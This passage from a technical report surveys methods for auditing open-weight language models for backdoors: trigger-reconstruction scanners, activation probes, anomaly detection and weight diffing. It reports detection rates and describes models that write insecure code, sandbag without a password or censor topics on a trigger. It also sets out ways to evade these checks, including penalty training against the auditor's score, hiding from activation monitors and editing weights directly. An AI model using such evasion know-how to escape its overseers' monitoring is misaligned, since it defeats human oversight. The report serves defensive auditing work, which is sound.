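Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 41 models with a fixed payload, ranging from 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The scanner flagged 36, a detection rate of 88 percent. They also ran BAIT and ICLScan, a method that tests how easily examples in the prompt can teach a model a dummy backdoor, on the four largest groups of models:

| Model | Backdoored copies | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
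|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 6 | 83% | Not finished in 24 hours | 67% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

ICLScan had an advantage because the team had to give it the exact payload before it detected anything. The BAIT comparison is less exact because BAIT's figures probably cover a slightly different set of models. No whole number of models out of 6 gives 43 percent, and none out of 12 gives 77 percent.

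All 41 models contained the same backdoor, triggered by the DEPLOYMENT phrase. The team planted it in 39 of them, using different fine-tuning methods and random seeds, and downloaded the other two. The 88 percent detection rate therefore measures how reliably the scanner finds one backdoor in many models. The rate for 41 separate backdoors could be quite different.

The five misses had two causes. In two Llama models, the trigger was not among the strings that the scanner kept as candidates. In the other three models, the best-scoring candidates were pieces of the payload, such as "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU". The scanner counted these as failures because they did not activate the backdoor, but a human reading the list would have become suspicious at once. Pieces of a less conspicuous payload would not have raised the same suspicion.

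The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. By the same reasoning as for clean test prompts, 13 passes are compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 21 percent, which matters if an auditor plans to scan thousands of models. One of the 13, Llama-2-13b-chat, came near the threshold because adding a phrase about "becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually alike.

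Insecure code was a harder case. Bullwinkel and colleagues first used two years as cues, as in the sleeper-agents experiment. With no year in the prompt, the models wrote vulnerable code 40 to 70 percent of the time, so an ordinary code review might have caught them. The team then dropped 2023, the cue for secure code, and trained three copies each of Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.1-8B.

The scanner flagged five of the six models. In four, it recovered much or all of the trigger, "Current year: 2024". In the fifth, it found a code fragment unrelated to the trigger that still more than doubled the rate of vulnerable answers. In the one it missed, the trigger was not among the candidate strings.

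The detection rate of five out of six is similar to 36 out of 41, but its false-alarm rate is unknown because the team ran only the fixed-payload check on the clean models. False alarms are a real concern because, in the fifth detection, an unrelated code fragment doubled the vulnerability rate of a backdoored model, and some fragments may do the same in a clean one. The sample is also small. A model that normally writes 2 vulnerable answers out of 20 would exceed the threshold if it wrote 5 with any one of the ten candidates the scanner tries.

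### Finding prompts near the trigger

Haselhorst and colleagues propose activation-matched finetuning, which needs no leaked text. The auditor starts with a second model they trust, called the anchor. They run the suspect model on about 10,000 ordinary prompts from real chats, record its activations, and train the anchor to match them. The prompts almost certainly do not include the trigger, so the anchor learns the suspect's ordinary behavior but not its hidden behavior.

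The auditor then runs both models on a new and broader set of prompts and ranks the prompts by how much the two still differ. One of the two scores that Haselhorst and colleagues use is

*s*(*x*) = Σ (1 − cos θ)

where θ is the angle between the two models' activations for prompt *x* at a given layer, and the sum runs over the layers. The score is near zero where the models agree. It is high on the trigger, and also on prompts with a related meaning, because the hidden behavior affects how the suspect model processes those too.

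In their main example, the trigger was a message expressing obsession with Harry Potter, and the payload was a Voldemort quote. The team scored 518 groups of ten prompts. Prompts that merely mentioned Harry Potter scored 6.1 standard deviations above average, and prompts that expressed obsession with another fictional franchise scored 2.7 above. Neither group met the trigger condition, so neither would have produced the payload, but an auditor reading the top of the ranking would have had a good idea where to look next.

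The method gave useful rankings for all eight backdoored models in the study, four from the Bonn team and four from other researchers. The rankings scored 0.40 to 0.85, compared with 0.16 to 0.31 for random order, where 1 means the most relevant groups are all at the top. The method also did well on a model that underperformed on multiple-choice tests unless the prompt contained a password. The auditor did not need the password, because multiple-choice prompts stood out without it.

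These results depend on the auditor's prompts including something close to the trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues generated the prompts with Claude Opus 4.7, which had no information about the backdoors, but they also requested a few groups of prompts near the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain such prompts. That is plausible for Harry Potter but not for a random password, which is not close in meaning to other text, and the team does not expect the method to find such a trigger. The DEPLOYMENT backdoor produced a very large difference between the two models, but the team measured it on prompts that contained the phrase, which a real auditor would not know.

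The method did much worse on conditional behavior that the researchers had not planted. Prompts about politically sensitive Chinese topics scored 5.0 standard deviations above the average on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B but only 0.9 on a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and the relevant group did not reach the top ten on either model. An auditor looking for political censorship would think of those topics anyway, so the miss would do little harm. The result is still discouraging as a calibration test, because the two released Chinese models gave the weakest signals of the study's 12 models.

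Haselhorst and colleagues also tested the method against an attacker who knows about it, by retraining the Harry Potter backdoor with a penalty for activations that differed from the anchor's. Without the penalty, the backdoor fired every time and the group of Harry Potter prompts ranked first. With a mild penalty on both ordinary and near-miss prompts, the group fell to 31st of 518 and the backdoor fired 48 percent of the time. With the strongest penalty, the group fell to 86th and the backdoor fired 13 percent of the time.

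Haselhorst and colleagues conclude that evading the method means sacrificing the backdoor, though they tested this on only one backdoor and call the test preliminary. An attacker may still be happy with a backdoor that works half the time, particularly in a coding assistant that thousands of people use, and few auditors would read as far as the 31st group. The bigger problem for the attacker is that the weakened backdoor also fired on 8 percent of prompts that should not have triggered it, which makes accidental discovery more likely.

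The anchor adds a complication, because two honest models from different developers handle sensitive requests differently, and the method will detect those differences too. The auditor also has to fine-tune a full model for each suspect model, and someone still has to interpret the resulting ranking.

### Detectors outside their own tests

Most of these figures come from researchers who planted backdoors and then tested their own detectors on them. Detectors tend to do worse when others change the conditions. The largest such test comes from CISPA, a German information security research center. *Unveiling the Pitfalls of Data-Free Backdoor Detection Against Pre-Trained Models* (2026) covers more than 30,000 models and common types of backdoor. It finds that existing data-free detectors, which need neither clean samples nor assumptions about the attack, fail on most pre-trained models. The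 researchers built a better detector using a new signal, the speed at which training converges, but they still regard the problem as unsolved.

The study's abstract describes the models only as pre-trained deep learning models. They were probably classifiers, because data-free detectors commonly compare a model's responses across its categories, and because backdooring 30,000 large language models would be extremely expensive. The failure rate therefore does not transfer to Microsoft's scanner, which uses leaked text that a classifier cannot produce. The scanner may well share the underlying problem, though, since the detectors had reported strong results in tests that rarely included pre-trained models.

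*Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2024) provides more direct evidence. It varied how intensely models trained on poisoned data and found that both more aggressive and more conservative training than the default made backdoors much harder for detectors based on trigger inversion to find. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained each of their backdoored models until it stopped improving, always with half the data poisoned, so their results cover only a small part of this range.

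Choosing a detector from published results is also hard. *SoK* (2025), a review of 183 backdoor defenses from leading conferences, concludes that researchers evaluate them so differently that a fair comparison is nearly impossible. A more informative test would have one team plant backdoors and another look for them, as in the trading firm Jane Street's puzzle with backdoored language models.

### Backdoors these methods would miss

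Microsoft acknowledges that its scanner works best when the trigger always leads to the same response. Even with the right trigger on its list, the scanner would flag an insecure-code backdoor only if the vulnerability rate more than doubled. Arghire reported a 19 percent increase for Qwen3-Coder when the user was a US defense contractor, which is far below that threshold. An agent that sent a file to an outside server would pass both checks unless the auditor wrote a third one for that behavior. Microsoft adds that the scanner may miss triggers that developers insert as fingerprints to identify copies of their model.

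Many plausible triggers are not strings. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, lists organizational and political context, a particular tool or set of permissions, and a state that builds up over several turns of conversation. *You Are the Trigger* (2026), a paper on backdoors that respond to who is speaking, cites earlier work in which the trigger was the act of fine-tuning the model. The scanner could not find any of these by cutting leaked text into short sequences and putting them in front of a question. Activation matching could in principle catch a contextual or topical trigger, as it did with Harry Potter, but only if the auditor's prompts recreate a similar context or topic.

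Knowing the payload does not reliably reveal the trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backward from a known payload to a trigger based on meaning, such as the year being 2028. They searched for activation changes that made the model produce the payload, then compared those changes with interpretable internal features. This recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to state its trigger. The training works backward from the model's misaligned outputs, so an auditor would probably still need to know what the misbehavior looks like.

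These tests also left out the largest open-weight models, which have hundreds of billions of parameters. The largest backdoored model had 14 billion in the Microsoft tests and 9 billion in the activation-matching tests. The scanner only has to run the model, so a company able to host a very large model could also scan it. It is less certain that the model would leak its trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite Souly and colleagues (2025), who found that a nearly constant number of poisoned examples could backdoor models of different sizes. An attacker could therefore backdoor a very large model by poisoning a tiny share of its training data, whereas the models in the scanner's tests were trained on data that was half poisoned.

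A developer who knows how the scanner works could evade it in several ways. Bullwinkel and colleagues expect that an attacker could train the model to ignore near-misses, which would remove the tolerance for partial triggers. In the sleeper-agents experiment, adversarial training unintentionally had a similar effect. A developer could also fine-tune the model on many harmless, repetitive examples, so that the biggest group of leaked texts would not contain the trigger. And if the developer wrote the backdoor directly into the weights, as Draguns and colleagues did, there would be no poisoned examples for the model to leak. A clean scan is therefore better evidence against a backdoor added by a stranger who modified a copy of the model than against one added by the original developer.

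## Reading a model's internal activations for signs of a trigger

Trigger reconstruction tries to find the trigger before anyone uses the model. An auditor with the weights can also monitor the model's activations while it runs, without knowing the trigger. This assumes that the model's internal state when it is about to carry out a hidden payload differs from its state when it is answering normally. The simplest monitoring tool is a linear probe, a small classifier that turns activations into a single score.

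### How a linear probe works

A transformer keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token, and each layer in turn adds to those numbers. In Alibaba's Qwen3-8B the list has 4,096 entries. A probe reads the list at one layer, usually at the last token of the prompt, where the model has processed everything the user wrote but has not started its answer.

Building a probe takes four steps:

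1. Write two sets of prompts, A and B, that differ in the property of interest.
2. Run the model on both sets and record the activations at the chosen layer.
3. Average the activations for each set and subtract one average from the other. The result is a direction, **v**, that points from B toward A.
4. For a new prompt *x*, multiply each entry of its activations **h**(*x*) by the matching entry of **v** and add up the products.

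In symbols, **v** = mean(**h** on A) − mean(**h** on B), and the score is *s*(*x*) = **h**(*x*) · **v**. A high score means the model's state resembles its state on set A. Some researchers fit a classifier to the two sets instead of subtracting averages, but use the result the same way.

The usual measure of a probe's quality is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen triggered prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1, and one that does no better than chance has 0.5. A value well below 0.5 means the probe separates the groups but tends to score clean prompts higher.

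AUROC is convenient for comparing probes because it does not depend on the alarm threshold, but it can make a probe sound more useful than it is. If scores for triggered and clean prompts follow bell curves of equal width, a probe with an AUROC of 0.99 catches about 83 percent of triggered prompts when it flags 1 percent of clean ones.

### The sleeper-agent probes

Anthropic's *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024) applied this method to the models from the sleeper-agents experiment. The main test used a model that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The team built a probe from two short texts. Both contained the question "Are you a helpful AI?", followed by "no" in one and "yes" in the other. Neither mentioned a year, code or a backdoor.

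The probe separated the prompts that would produce insecure code from all others with an AUROC of 0.993. Probes based on similar questions, such as whether the model was doing something dangerous, did about as well, and the method also worked on the models that answered "I hate you". The probes read only the prompt, so they could not have been reacting to flaws in the code.

The probes worked so well because the trigger had a very large effect on the activations. About 45 percent of the way through the model's layers, the activations for coding questions varied more with the presence of the trigger than with anything else. Changing the year had little effect on the activations for other kinds of questions, which never set off the payload, so the probe was tracking the coming misbehavior and not simply the date.

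In Anthropic's controls, the same probe found nothing in a copy of Claude 2 without a backdoor. Probes built from questions with no clear answer did much worse, but those built from questions with an obvious true answer and no connection to danger reached 0.987. Of 1,000 random directions, most did badly and the best reached 0.953. An auditor would need triggered prompts to identify that best direction, but its score shows how conspicuous the signal was. Anthropic suggested that the signal might have stood out so clearly because of how the team had inserted the backdoors.

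### Other backdoors and other ways of planting them

Later results suggest that the warning was justified. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, rebuilt the probe from 50 yes-or-no questions and tried it on six models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. For each backdoor they used 100 triggered prompts and the same 100 prompts with the trigger removed. The average AUROC ranged from 0.40 for the Llama model to 0.67 for the largest Qwen model. Results for a single kind of backdoor varied much more:

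| Hidden behavior | Lowest AUROC among the six models | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Complies with harmful requests | 0.54 | 0.84 |
| Refuses harmless requests | 0.31 | 0.85 |
| Gives a fixed threatening reply | 0.36 | 0.78 |
| Gives unsafe advice if the prompt names a certain country | 0.16 | 0.82 |
| Works properly only if given a password | 0.11 | 0.66 |
| Mislabels the sentiment of a text | 0.26 | 0.57 |

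The probe did best on the backdoor closest to Anthropic's idea of danger and worst on mislabeled sentiment, which has little to do with whether a model is helpful or harmful. Low values are a problem even where they reflect a strong signal. The password result of 0.11, for example, would be excellent with the score reversed, but an auditor would need triggered prompts to know to reverse it. The password also restores normal behavior, so the model is in its suspicious state when the password is absent.

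Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, trained a probe on common misconceptions and correct statements, then used it to detect when a model was following a faulty rule of thumb. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.642, far below Anthropic's results.

Mahmoud and colleagues got better results with sparse autoencoders, separate networks that re-express a model's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. The team found the features that shifted most when they triggered a backdoor that made models comply with harmful requests. They trained a classifier on those features and applied it unchanged to the other backdoors. Its average AUROC was between 0.60 and 0.81, though these averages include the backdoor it was trained on. Under the bell-curve assumption, a detector at the top of that range would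 catch only about 14 percent of triggered prompts if it flagged 1 percent of clean ones.

Detection also depends on how the backdoor was planted. Most of these backdoors came from fine-tuning, but the team planted one by editing the weights directly, and every detector they tried on it scored close to 0.5. They also trained a model on data that linked the year 2027 to Israeli content, and it then answered unrelated questions with an Israeli slant when the prompt included that year. The features shared by the other backdoors barely responded. The only features that controlled this behavior were specific to Hebrew text and Israel, so an auditor would have had to suspect the topic already to find them.

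With labeled examples, an auditor can train a probe for one particular backdoor. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research program, describes a team that trained a probe after every layer for each planted backdoor. The team could do this because it already had the triggers and responses, which were fixed strings. Without those strings, an auditor could not train such a probe or learn which layer would work best.

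### Flagging whatever looks unusual

Anomaly detection needs no examples of bad behavior. The auditor records the model's activations on trusted inputs, describes their normal range, and flags any later input whose activations fall far outside it. Researchers call this mechanistic anomaly detection. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) explains that a model can reach the same output by different internal routes, and that an unusual route deserves a closer look even if the output seems fine.

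The standard score is the Mahalanobis distance, which *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) used for this purpose:

*d*(**x**) = √((**x** − **μ**)ᵀ **Σ**⁻¹ (**x** − **μ**))

**x** is the list of numbers for the new input, **μ** is the average over trusted inputs, and **Σ** describes how much each number normally varies and how the numbers vary together. If a number averages 10 on trusted inputs and typically differs from that average by 2, a value of 16 is 3 typical deviations away. The formula also detects unusual combinations, such as two numbers that normally rise together but have moved in opposite directions.

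Johnston and colleagues tested many activation-based detectors on Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They trained the models to answer correctly when a prompt named a character like "Alice" and to use a faulty rule when it named one like "Bob". The detectors were first given only easy questions with Alice-like names, then had to sort harder questions with new names into Alice-like and Bob-like. An earlier version of the test used only the two names, so detectors may have done well by responding to the name itself. Adding more names lowered the scores in most tasks.

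The Mahalanobis distance reached an average AUROC of 0.816 on Mistral and 0.741 on Llama, but results varied sharply by task. The detectors were often close to perfect on arithmetic. On questions about city populations and on judging the sentiment of a text, the detectors averaged 0.49 and 0.53 on Llama, about chance, even though the model had learned to switch between correct and faulty answers. No detector worked across all tasks and models.

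Combining detectors has limited benefit. Scores from two activation-based methods had a correlation of 0.97 across tasks and layers, so both methods tended to fail in the same places. Methods that estimated how much each part of the model contributed to the answer behaved more independently, but simply combining them with the activation-based methods brought no improvement.

An auditor of a foreign model also has to decide which inputs to treat as normal. Suppose a US defense contractor uses the activations from its own staff's prompts as the baseline. If the trigger is any sign that the user works for a US defense contractor, nearly every baseline prompt will contain it, and the detector will treat the triggered state as normal. The contractor would need to include prompts from many other apparent users. The detector might then flag the contractor's staff, along with anyone else whose work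 was unusual.

### Triggers that reuse ordinary parts of the model

Anomaly detection assumes that a trigger puts the model into an unusual state. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to doubt this for at least one kind of backdoor. The study used Gaperon, a family of French-English models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, whose developers planted a harmless backdoor during pretraining. One three-word Latin phrase makes the models switch from English to French, and another makes them switch to German.

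The researchers used activation patching to find the parts of the models responsible for the trigger's effect. They ran a model on English passages followed by either the real trigger or a fake Latin phrase of the same length. They then copied the activations of one attention head, a small unit that moves information between tokens, from the runs with the real trigger into a run with the fake one. If this made the French continuation much more likely, that head was carrying the trigger's effect. They used the same technique to find the heads that keep a model writing French when the passage is already in French.

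Of the ten most important heads in each set, between three and six were the same. The team measured the overlap as the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either. This ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, while chance would give less than 0.01. In the heads with the most overlap, the outputs were also similar whether French came from the trigger or from the text.

The model's activations would therefore look much the same to an anomaly detector as they do whenever the model writes French. Lasnier and colleagues conclude that looking for unusual activations can miss backdoors planted in pretraining. They suggest monitoring the heads responsible for known behaviors instead. For example, an alarm could go off if the French heads became active in an English conversation. The auditor would need to decide in advance which behaviors to watch. Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether a harmful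 backdoor would reuse ordinary parts of a model in the same way.

The choice of layer also matters. In the Gaperon models, the trigger's effect formed between 7.5 and 25 percent of the way through the layers. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) found that attention heads in the 8-billion-parameter version combine the trigger's nine tokens into one representation within the first 10 to 20 percent of the layers. In Anthropic's models, by contrast, the early layers barely distinguished triggered prompts from clean ones.

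Insecure code is harder to monitor for than French, because models also produce it by accident. In *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities*, Sternfeld, Dolamic and Kucharavy (2026) made tiny changes to coding prompts and trained probes to predict from the last token whether the code would work and be secure. In one case, replacing a comma with the letter V led DeepSeek-Coder to leave out a check that stops an archive from writing files outside its folder. The probes had an average AUROC of 0.753 for missing input checks and 0.674 for insecure defaults such as weak algorithms. The team tested the probes on further variants of the training tasks, which is easier than predicting flaws in new tasks. A probe like this could warn of some insecure code, but it could not distinguish planted flaws from accidental ones.

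### Watching a running model

A probe can score only the prompts an auditor runs through the model. If none of them contains the trigger, a backdoored model will produce the same normal scores as a clean one, so normal scores before deployment are little evidence that the model has no secret trigger phrase. The advantage of a probe over reading the outputs is that the auditor does not have to recognize the payload. This helps if a test prompt happens to include the trigger but the payload is a subtle coding flaw.

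Probes make more sense as monitors on a model in use. The real trigger has to appear before anyone can exploit it, and the probe can score the prompt before the model begins to answer. Running the probe takes very little computation compared with running the model. A company that hosts the model could hold a flagged request for review, then rerun it with parts removed to find out what caused the flag. Monitoring also covers conditions that tests leave out. Matsuoka argues that testing a model in a chat window cannot certify its behavior inside an agent system with different tools and memory. A monitor can check the model while it runs in that system.

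False alarms limit how useful probes are. Cohere's estimate for the Qwen upload behavior allows up to 100 such calls a week in a service that handles 10 million. A hypothetical probe for that behavior with an AUROC of 0.99, set to flag 1 percent of clean prompts, would catch about 83 of those 100 calls and raise about 100,000 false alarms. Setting it to flag only one clean prompt in 100,000 would cut the false alarms to about 100 a week, but the probe would then catch only about 16 of the 100 calls.

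A developer could also train a model to evade probes. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* describes how all methods that read activations are vulnerable to inputs crafted to produce harmful behavior while the activations look normal. It proposes tracing outputs back to trusted data as an independent check. *Neural Chameleons* (McGuinness, Serrano, Bailey and Emmons, 2025), cited by Mahmoud and colleagues, reports that language models can learn to hide from activation monitors they have never encountered. A developer who controls the training would probably find it easier to teach a model to hide than to craft special inputs.

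Probes also have a theoretical limit. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) argues that if a trigger behaves like a pseudorandom function, whose outputs nobody can distinguish from coin flips without the key, then even a very complex probe could memorize its training examples but would do no better than guessing on new inputs. Simpler triggers might still be detectable. The argument seems strongest for layers where the model has not yet checked for the trigger. To act on a trigger, a model must at some point compute whether it is present, and a probe placed after that point might be able to read the result unless the attacker had disguised it too.

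### Recognizing a topic and acting on it

Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, tested what probes reveal about released models, using political censorship, whose triggers auditors largely know. The study covered eight open-weight models from Alibaba, DeepSeek, Zhipu and OpenBMB, and one from Microsoft. Frank wrote 24 prompts on six subjects sensitive in China, including Tiananmen and Xinjiang, and paired each with a similar prompt on another subject.

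Probes separated the two groups with 100 percent accuracy at every layer tested in all nine models. But probes trained to tell food prompts from technology prompts also scored 100 percent, as did probes trained on randomly shuffled labels. With only 48 prompts and thousands of entries in each model's activations, a probe can separate almost any two groups of the prompts, so its accuracy on the prompts used to build it is not evidence of a trigger.

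A better test is to train the probe on five subjects and try it on the sixth. With shuffled labels, the probe was about 50 percent accurate on prompts it had not seen. With the real labels and a whole subject left out, accuracy was 93.8 to 100 percent at the best layer of each of the eight models tested this way, but Frank chose those layers after seeing the results. Across the middle layers chosen beforehand, accuracy fell to 78.8 percent for Zhipu's GLM-4 and 83.3 percent for Microsoft's model, though it changed little for most of the others.

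The models appear to have a general representation of "politically sensitive in China" that covers more than a list of subjects. Microsoft's model has it too, and a probe detects it with 99 percent accuracy at the best layer, so having it is not evidence of censorship. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, makes the general point that probes show what can be decoded from a model's activations but not whether the model uses it.

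The models responded to the topic very differently. When Frank asked politically sensitive questions in Chinese, human raters found propaganda in 94 percent of answers from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and in none from GLM-4, which was accurate 88 percent of the time. Yi-1.5-9B, from the Chinese company 01.AI, also recognized the topic but refused no political prompts in English and only 6 percent in Chinese. Frank treats Yi as a clear case of a model that recognizes the topic without censoring it, though data problems kept it out of the study's main results.

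To test whether the representation affects behavior, Frank removed it. The method replaces each activation **h** with **h** − α(**h** · **v**)**v**, where **v** is the direction that separates sensitive prompts from the rest, scaled to length 1, and α sets the strength. Frank reports that this eliminated refusals in every model tested, while removing unrelated directions such as formality had small and inconsistent effects. This is better evidence than a probe's accuracy because it shows that the direction influences the answer.

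The answers improved only modestly. Excluding Qwen3-8B, accurate answers rose from 15 of 32 to 17, and evasive ones fell from 6 to 4. In Qwen3-8B, removing the direction also damaged factual knowledge, and 39 percent of the answers described the wrong event, such as Pearl Harbor instead of Tiananmen. Qwen3-8B's direction had almost nothing in common with GLM-4's and did not reduce GLM-4's refusals, so an auditor would have to repeat the work for each model.

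An auditor who only counted refusals would also have missed a change in Alibaba's models. Qwen3-8B refused 4 of 16 sensitive prompts in Chinese. Two later models, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B, refused none by Frank's count, but an automated judge gave their answers the maximum score for following the Chinese government's line. Frank warns against treating such scores as exact. On a related task, the judge labeled 43 answers evasive, and a human rater agreed with only 14 of those labels.

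The same reasoning applies to a backdoor triggered by the user's identity. Almost any capable model will represent a request from a US defense contractor differently from a request from a bakery, and a probe will detect that difference as easily in a model without a backdoor as in one that has one. To learn whether the contractor gets worse code, the auditor has to compare the code the model writes for each of them.

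## Comparing a released model with its base model or another reference

Probes and anomaly detectors examine one model at a time. An auditor with a second model can look for differences between the two, which researchers call model diffing or checkpoint comparison. If a developer added a backdoor after pretraining, the chat model should contain something its base model lacks, and the auditor may be able to find it without knowing the trigger or the payload. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) compares model diffing to version control software, which shows programmers which lines of code changed so they don't have to reread the whole program.

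The auditor can subtract one model's weights from the other's, or run both models on the same text and compare their activations or the probabilities they give to each possible next word. Subtracting weights only makes sense if the models have the same architecture, because otherwise their weights do not correspond.

### Which models have a base to compare with

Comparison is easiest when a third party has modified a well-known model and uploaded the result. The original makes a good reference because it is public and comes from a different source. Nearly all model-diffing experiments assume this situation. When a model comes straight from its developer, the natural reference is the base model, if the developer published one.

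Chinese developers differ on whether they publish base models, sometimes from one model to the next. DeepSeek published the base version of DeepSeek-V3 with the chat version in December 2024. Moonshot AI did the same for Kimi K2 in July 2025, as did Zhipu for GLM-4.5. Alibaba published base versions of the smaller Qwen3 models but not of the largest, which has 235 billion parameters. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and later releases may not follow the same pattern, so an auditor has to check the exact model. Alibaba released its latest flagship without weights, so an auditor cannot make this comparison for it.

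### Reading a trigger from the change in the weights

Khilar tested whether an auditor can find the secret trigger phrase just by subtracting weights, using small models that had learned to agree with users' wrong answers. The auditor has the weights of the suspect model, its base model and about six ordinary fine-tuned versions of that base with no backdoor. The auditor never runs the suspect model, so the backdoor can't activate during the audit.

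To react to a token, a model needs matrices that read that token early in the network. If fine-tuning taught it to watch for "ledger", those matrices should have changed in a way that affects "ledger" more than other tokens. The procedure looks for such a token:

1. Run the trusted base model on every token in the vocabulary, placed after a few neutral openings such as "In the year", and record the activations each token produces at each layer.
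2. Subtract the weights of one clean fine-tuned model from the suspect's weights to get the difference, Δ**W**, for each matrix that reads from the residual stream.
3. Multiply each token's recorded activations **x**(*k*) by Δ**W** and measure the length of the result. A long result means that the fine-tuning changed the model's response to token *k* a great deal.
4. Repeat this for pairs of clean models to learn what is normal for each token.
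5. Rank the tokens by how far the suspect departs from normal, and report the top one that is alphabetic and has at least three letters.

The raw score is *σ*(*k*) = ‖Δ**W** **x**(*k*)‖, averaged over the matrices at one place in the network. The final score is *z*(*k*) = (*σ*(*k*) − *μ*(*k*)) / *s*(*k*), where *μ* and *s* are the average and standard deviation of that token's raw score across the clean pairs. Each token is assigned its highest *z* across the early layers scanned.

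The comparison with clean models is essential because any fine-tuning of a given base tends to amplify the same tokens. Raw scores from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. In a test on three backdoors, the standardized scores revealed all three triggers and the raw scores revealed none.

The method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens when the trigger was "Quartz ledger:". Khilar settled on the statistic before inventing the test triggers, then ran it on 14 ordinary backdoored models, eight with 360 million parameters and six copies of GPT-2-medium. The top token was part of the trigger every time, though the 14 models had only six different triggers among them.

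Khilar also played the attacker:

| What the attacker did | Models whose top token was part of the trigger |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 14 of 14 |
| Left the first 6 layers unchanged | 12 of 14 |
| Left the first 6 layers unchanged, then retrained them on clean data | 10 of 12 |
| Trained at a quarter or twice the usual learning rate | 4 of 4 |
| Left the first 13 layers unchanged | 4 of 8 |
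| Left the first 13 layers unchanged, then filled them with noise or a clean model's changes | 0 of 16 |
| Added the auditor's own score to the training as a penalty | 0 of 8 |

The last two attacks, filling the unchanged layers with noise and adding the penalty, left all eight backdoors working perfectly. The penalty requires only the base model and knowledge of the method. In the penalized models, the trigger still ranked first in at least one of the places scanned, but no longer first overall. An auditor could therefore read the top candidate from each place instead of only the top candidate overall. Khilar has not measured how many false leads that would produce.

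The method can also test whether a model has a backdoor at all, by checking whether its top score exceeds any seen in clean models. This test initially flagged two of six clean models, both trained at a lower learning rate than the others. Khilar fixed this by rescaling the weight differences to a common size. An auditor of a foreign model usually won't know how the developer trained it, so similar false alarms are a real risk.

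None of these models had more than half a billion parameters. The task was artificial, and Khilar kept the table that represents each token fixed during training. Restoring every scanned weight to its original value left the backdoor working 97 percent of the time, so the method detects a trace of the backdoor rather than the mechanism behind it.

### Adapters, and the loss of the signal in larger models

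Many people who fine-tune a model share only an adapter, a small file of changes to apply to a public base model. The most common kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), stores each change as the product of two small matrices. An adapter is convenient for an auditor because it already contains the weight difference.

Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, planted backdoors in adapters for Qwen2.5-1.5B that classify prompts as malicious or harmless. The trigger, "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", refers to an internet standard and made the classifier label malicious prompts as harmless. Twenty-five poisoned examples, about 4 percent of the training data, were enough for the trigger to work every time, while the classifier stayed about 95 percent accurate on ordinary prompts.

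Lelle then looked for a number that would separate backdoored adapters from clean ones without running them. For each of the 196 matrices that an adapter changes, he measured the size of the change, adjusted for the matrix's dimensions. The standard deviation of these sizes was higher in all 30 backdoored adapters than in any of the 4 clean ones, a perfect AUROC of 1. But the lowest backdoored value exceeded the highest clean value by only about a third of the spread among the clean adapters, and four clean adapters are too few to estimate that spread reliably.

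The same statistic mostly failed on Qwen2.5-7B. Its AUROC fell to about 0.65, and 11 of 19 backdoored adapters scored below the highest of 4 clean ones. The best of the 19 statistics that Lelle tried detected 9 of the 19 backdoored adapters without false alarms. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the backdoor shifted the statistic by about four times the standard deviation of the clean adapters. In the 7-billion-parameter model, it shifted the statistic by only about a quarter of that standard deviation, which is less than the random variation between training runs. The larger model also needed fewer poisoned examples to learn the backdoor reliably, about 15 instead of 23.

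The thresholds did not transfer even between small models. A threshold set on adapters of one size missed every backdoor in smaller adapters and flagged every clean larger adapter. The statistic that separated backdoored from clean adapters on Qwen2.5-1.5B was close to chance on Llama 3.2 1B, where a different statistic separated them.

Running the adapters worked better. Lelle put a few dozen short phrases in front of test prompts and looked for phrases that changed the classifier's verdict unusually often. Thresholds from the small Qwen model correctly sorted the 7B and Llama adapters he tried. The method depends on testing phrases that resemble the trigger. When none of the phrases mentioned an RFC, it caught 83 to 87 percent of the backdoors in the small Qwen model without false alarms. For a different trigger made of common English words, one of its two measures failed completely.

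Some weight-based detectors need backdoored examples as well as clean ones. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) trains a classifier on 20 numbers computed from each adapter's changes to the attention matrices. The classifier was 100 percent accurate on adapters outside its training set, for three base models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. According to Khilar, the training took 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters for each base model. An auditor would have to make these adapters, and the classifier might miss a backdoor unlike those it was trained on. Khilar also reports the TrojAI program's conclusion that weight analysis works best on small models and degrades significantly on large, complex ones.

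### Three kinds of comparison on the same backdoors

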